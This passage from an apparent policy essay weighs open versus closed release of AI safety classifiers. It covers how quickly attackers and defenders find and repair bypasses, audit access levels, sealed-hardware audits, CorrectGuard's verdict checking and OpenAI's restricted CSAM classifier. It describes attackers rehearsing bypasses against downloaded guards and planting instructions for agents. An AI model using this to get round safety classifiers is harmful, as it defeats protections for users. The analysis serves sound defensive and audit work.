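If the repair is immediate, the result doesn't depend on λ and Anderson's symmetry holds again. But if the repair takes four weeks, opening the guard cuts the defenders' chance from 72% to 49%. More friendly testers can't make up for this loss, because even if they found the weakness instantly, attackers working faster against the open guard would have a 39% chance of finding it before the repair arrived.

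But people who hold the weights may not need to wait four weeks. A deployer can tighten the threshold, put a simple rule in front of the guard or retrain its own copy. If that takes a day, the deployer's chance is 79%, compared with 72% for someone who waits a month for a closed guard's provider to repair it. This advantage goes to businesses with engineers. A forum that downloaded a guard last year and never updated it has the chance in the bottom right cell of the table, or a worse one, because nobody can recall its copy. Anderson cites security researcher Eric Rescorla's related worry that publishing a repair barely improves the systems that install it but makes the rest trivial to attack.

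Weaknesses found in an open guard sometimes also appear in closed ones, particularly if the models share training data or a base model. However, this does not happen reliably enough for a test of one to replace a test of the other.

Unlike the misses discussed above, false positives usually involve no attacker. Someone might provoke a filter into blocking a rival's posts, but an attacker gains nothing from learning that it blocks a gas detection tube or an affectionate message in dialect. Disclosing these errors helps the people who can fix them and hardly anyone else, so it belongs in Swire's open-source box even when disclosing misses does not.

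Openness also lets outsiders check how a guard was built. Na could test whether guards need to reason because GuardReasoner had released both its training examples and its finished models. Na also trained a version without GuardReasoner's second training stage. It scored 81.93, compared with 82.05 for the released model, so the second stage had contributed very little, which querying a hosted guard could not have revealed.

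### Access for auditors without publication

A developer can give an auditor the weights without releasing them publicly. The best-known argument for deeper access, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), concerns auditors only. It distinguishes several levels of access. Grey-box access gives the auditor some internal information, such as probabilities, along with the system's answers. White-box access gives the auditor everything inside the model, including the weights and the ability to retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

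Several of their objections to black-box audits apply directly to gatekeeper models. An auditor who can only query a finished product can't study its input and output filters separately, a limitation that also affected the tests of whole chatbots. The choice of queries also biases the result, and a developer who knows the test can correct the answers to those queries without correcting the underlying fault. White-box methods find unusual failures more reliably, so there is more reason to trust a model that withstands them.

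*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum every auditor should have. It argues that full access to the training process is often unnecessary. Black-box evidence comes from the system itself, so an auditor can attribute a bad result to it without interpreting its internals. The same test also works on different models and can still be used after a provider retrains one. The paper accepts that such tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and would give auditors further access depending on what they have to prove.

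For guards, the two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. An auditor can estimate a guard's false positive rate in two dialects from labelled posts and the guard's verdicts, and having the weights would mainly make the job faster. To argue that no easy bypass exists, the auditor has to search for the worst case, which is much harder with only black-box access. Verdicts alone are also not enough to trace a known fault, such as Perspective's with German, to its cause.

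Neither paper argues for publishing weights. Casper and colleagues devote part of theirs to how auditors could get deep access without leaks, which would make little sense if the weights were already public.

### Reasons for release and for secrecy

The case for releasing guards is mostly about who can use them. When Meta released the weights of the first Llama Guard in 2023, it invited researchers to adapt the model, and gpt-oss-safeguard is built for adaptation. ROOST, an organisation that builds free safety tools for online services, argues that access to such tools is unequal. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. Many of these providers lack the tools. ROOST's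 program Coop gives them queues for human review, a record of decisions, appeals and a way to send reports, and they can run it on their own computers.

These are good reasons to make safety tools cheap and adaptable, but weaker reasons to publish weights, because a free hosted service also solves the cost problem. The weights matter more to a deployer that can't send its users' messages to another company or needs to retrain the guard on its own cases.

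Providers give several reasons for secrecy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists trade secrets, security and privacy among the interests that audits must balance against access, along with auditors' limited resources. While lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google is partly right about guards, because a neural network's source code reveals little about its behaviour. But that is a reason to ask for the weights and training data, which Google's remark doesn't address.

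Criticism and possible liability are also a major obstacle to disclosure, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. ROOST calls the result a "tragedy of first movers". The first company to publish its error rates looks worse than rivals that publish nothing, even if its product is better.

A security reason for keeping one document secret can be irrelevant to another, and embarrassment isn't a security reason. Secrecy can also hide weakness for a long time. Anderson describes the processors that banks use to protect customers' PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the industry paid attention to their obscure designs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Its long record without a public failure was mainly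 evidence that few people had examined it.

Anderson wanted studies of programs that had split into an open and a closed version, to see which became more secure. No such comparison seems to exist for guards, so both sides argue largely by analogy.

### Six things a provider can publish

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse for this decision, because a provider can publish some parts of a guard and keep others.

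| Item | What outsiders could check | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Whether a verdict followed the rules | A clearer idea of where the limits are |
| Categories | Whether test labels match the guard's | Very little |
| Error rates | Whom the mistakes affect and how often | Little, unless the breakdown is very fine |
| Thresholds | How scores became verdicts | Little without the scores |
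| Training data | Skewed labels and missing groups | Material for training a similar guard |
| Weights | The verdict on any input, at every threshold | Unlimited private rehearsal |

Disclosing the items in the first four rows provides most of the benefit to people whom a filter wrongly blocks and does little to weaken security. A policy text may be the exception if it is detailed enough to teach readers how to cause harm, which is a real problem for a weapons classifier but not for a forum's rules on insults. Anthropic's published list of permitted and prohibited cyber tasks suggests that a policy can be detailed enough to be useful without teaching harm.

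An attacker learns almost nothing from a single miss rate, but could use a table of miss rates for hundreds of narrow topics to find where the guard is weak. A provider could publish false positive rates in as much detail as the sample allows, report misses in broader groups, and give the detailed breakdown of misses to vetted auditors.

Publishing a guard's training data can help attackers build a similar guard. LeanGuard matched the scores of larger guards after Na trained it on a public collection. A copy made this way wouldn't be exact, but it might be close enough for attackers to practise on. Some data can't be published in any case, because it contains private messages or is illegal to possess.

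### Supervised access and secure hardware

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any test on a model, including tests that need its internal workings, but not copy its parameters. The provider can offer this through a special interface or in a secure research room, backed by a legal agreement.

For a guard, the provider would freeze the version and hand over its policy, threshold and known weaknesses. The auditor would send in test programs, collect scores and internal measurements, and look for wrongful blocks and bypasses. The provider would then get time to repair anything dangerous before the auditor published the rates. Government testers had part of this arrangement with Anthropic's classifiers but published almost no figures, so the agreement should settle publication rights before testing starts. A deadline for repairs also helps. Anderson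 recalls giving one vendor time to fix a flaw before publication, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

Secure hardware could reduce the need for trust on both sides. Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the owner of the machine can't read. An audit inside one would go roughly like this:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a test program, and the provider loads it into the sealed area together with the guard.
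2. The processor computes a hash of everything it has loaded and signs it.
3. The auditor checks the signature and sends encrypted test items that only the sealed area can decrypt.
4. The program runs the items through the guard, counts the errors for each group and releases only the counts.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the provider never sees the test items. Both still have to trust the maker of the processor. The hash proves only which guard the auditor tested. To show that customers get the same guard, the provider would also have to run its public service in sealed areas and let outsiders check the hash there.

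### CorrectGuard

Another obstacle is that some business customers pay for a service on the condition that no employee of the provider looks at their messages. The provider then sees its guard's verdicts but can't label the messages. In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) try to estimate which of those verdicts are right.

They took 13 public datasets, ran a guard on them and recorded whether each verdict matched the label. A second model then learned from these records to estimate

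c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

which is the probability that the guard's verdict ŷ on the text x equals the true label y. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, they trained it on 12 datasets, tested it on the thirteenth and repeated this for each dataset. Three open-weight guards stood in for closed ones. The best results came from giving GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples and asking it whether the guard was right.

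| Guard | Guard's verdicts that were right | CorrectGuard's judgements that were right | Guard's errors that CorrectGuard caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 69% | 83% | 62% |

CorrectGuard is in effect a second guard, which explains the large improvement. A guard here has only two possible verdicts, so saying that one is wrong amounts to giving the other. The 79% to 84% is therefore CorrectGuard's own accuracy at telling safe text from unsafe. If GPT-5.4 is better at this than a small guard, it will catch many of the small guard's mistakes, but it will miss the ones it shares, and somebody has to audit it too.

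The method's confidence is a poor guide to the guard's error rate. Among the versions that gave probabilities, even the best calibrated was off by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to rank verdicts, not to estimate a guard's overall accuracy. If a provider accepted only the verdicts ranked most reliable and allowed a 10% error rate among them, it could keep 24% to 36% of all verdicts, depending on the guard, and would have to send the rest to a stronger check.

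With Granite Guardian, the best versions improved on 11 of the 13 datasets, but one of the exceptions was OpenOrca, the only dataset with only harmless requests. Real traffic is mostly harmless, so this result should worry deployers most.

In the strictest setting, where not even a machine is allowed to read the text, Faulkner and colleagues replaced each message with a noisy 3,072-bit fingerprint. The gain almost disappeared, ranging from −0.5 to 3.1 percentage points.

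An outsider couldn't run any of this on real traffic, because only the provider or deployer has the messages. CorrectGuard would help a company decide which verdicts to review, and an auditor could ask to see the results. But CorrectGuard doesn't replace a labelled sample.

### A restricted release in practice

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that vetted organisations can use it free through OpenAI's API, so they send images and get results without receiving the weights. ROOST adds that applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. A small company can do both with Coop.

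Vetting users makes sense here because an offender with unrestricted access could check which images the classifier misses. Publishing the weights would let offenders run the same check without leaving a record.

OpenAI nevertheless published a model card for the classifier (OpenAI, 2026) that covers definitions, training data, error rates, demographic performance and known limitations. ROOST calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier correctly flagged 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for Black children was therefore 38.7%, about two and a half times the next-highest rate. They warn that the figures describe real use only if the test images resemble real ones, and that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance.

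That is a serious fault, and OpenAI could disclose it without telling offenders which images would get through. Competing services may be better or worse, but nobody outside the companies that make them can tell, because those companies don't publish such cards.

Early customer results also show why a deployer needs its own figures. Reviewers at fal, an AI company, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures measure different things, since a company may confirm an image without banning anybody, but a difference in base rates alone could produce a precision gap that large.

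Under this arrangement, the provider still controls the main figures. The test images came from past cases under controlled access, and independent researchers can't legally assemble their own collection. OpenAI's card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of such tools. If ROOST gets access to suitable test data, its research would provide an outside check on the provider's well-documented test.

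### Which guards to open

For hate-speech moderation, an open guard helps defenders more than attackers. The main harm to audit is bias, much of it false positives, and a bypass usually lets through one more abusive post, which people can still report and remove. Many businesses that use these filters are too small to run their own audits, so they benefit a lot from other people's. Providers have little security reason to withhold the guard's policy, thresholds or error rates by group, and only a modest one to withhold its weights. Attackers will practise against an open guard, but they can already do that with a hosted filter by posting and seeing what stays up.

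With permission classifiers for AI agents, it is harder to tell whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. A company that deploys one will probably be the victim if it wrongly allows a harmful action, so the company has a strong reason to test the classifier on its own systems and fix it quickly. But an attacker who can plant instructions in what the agent reads would also benefit from practicing against the classifier in private. Open weights may suit a company with engineers and backups but be a bad idea for one that can do nothing until the next release.

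For classifiers that guard against biological or chemical weapons, one successful bypass can matter more than thousands of wrongful blocks. Repairs take weeks, and attackers who download a copy can make unlimited attempts that nobody records. The weights should therefore stay closed, with deep access for vetted testers who have the right to publish rates. Providers should still publish the false positive rate. Such a classifier also blocks toxicologists and virologists, and a provider can report how often this happens without revealing anything about the requests that get through.
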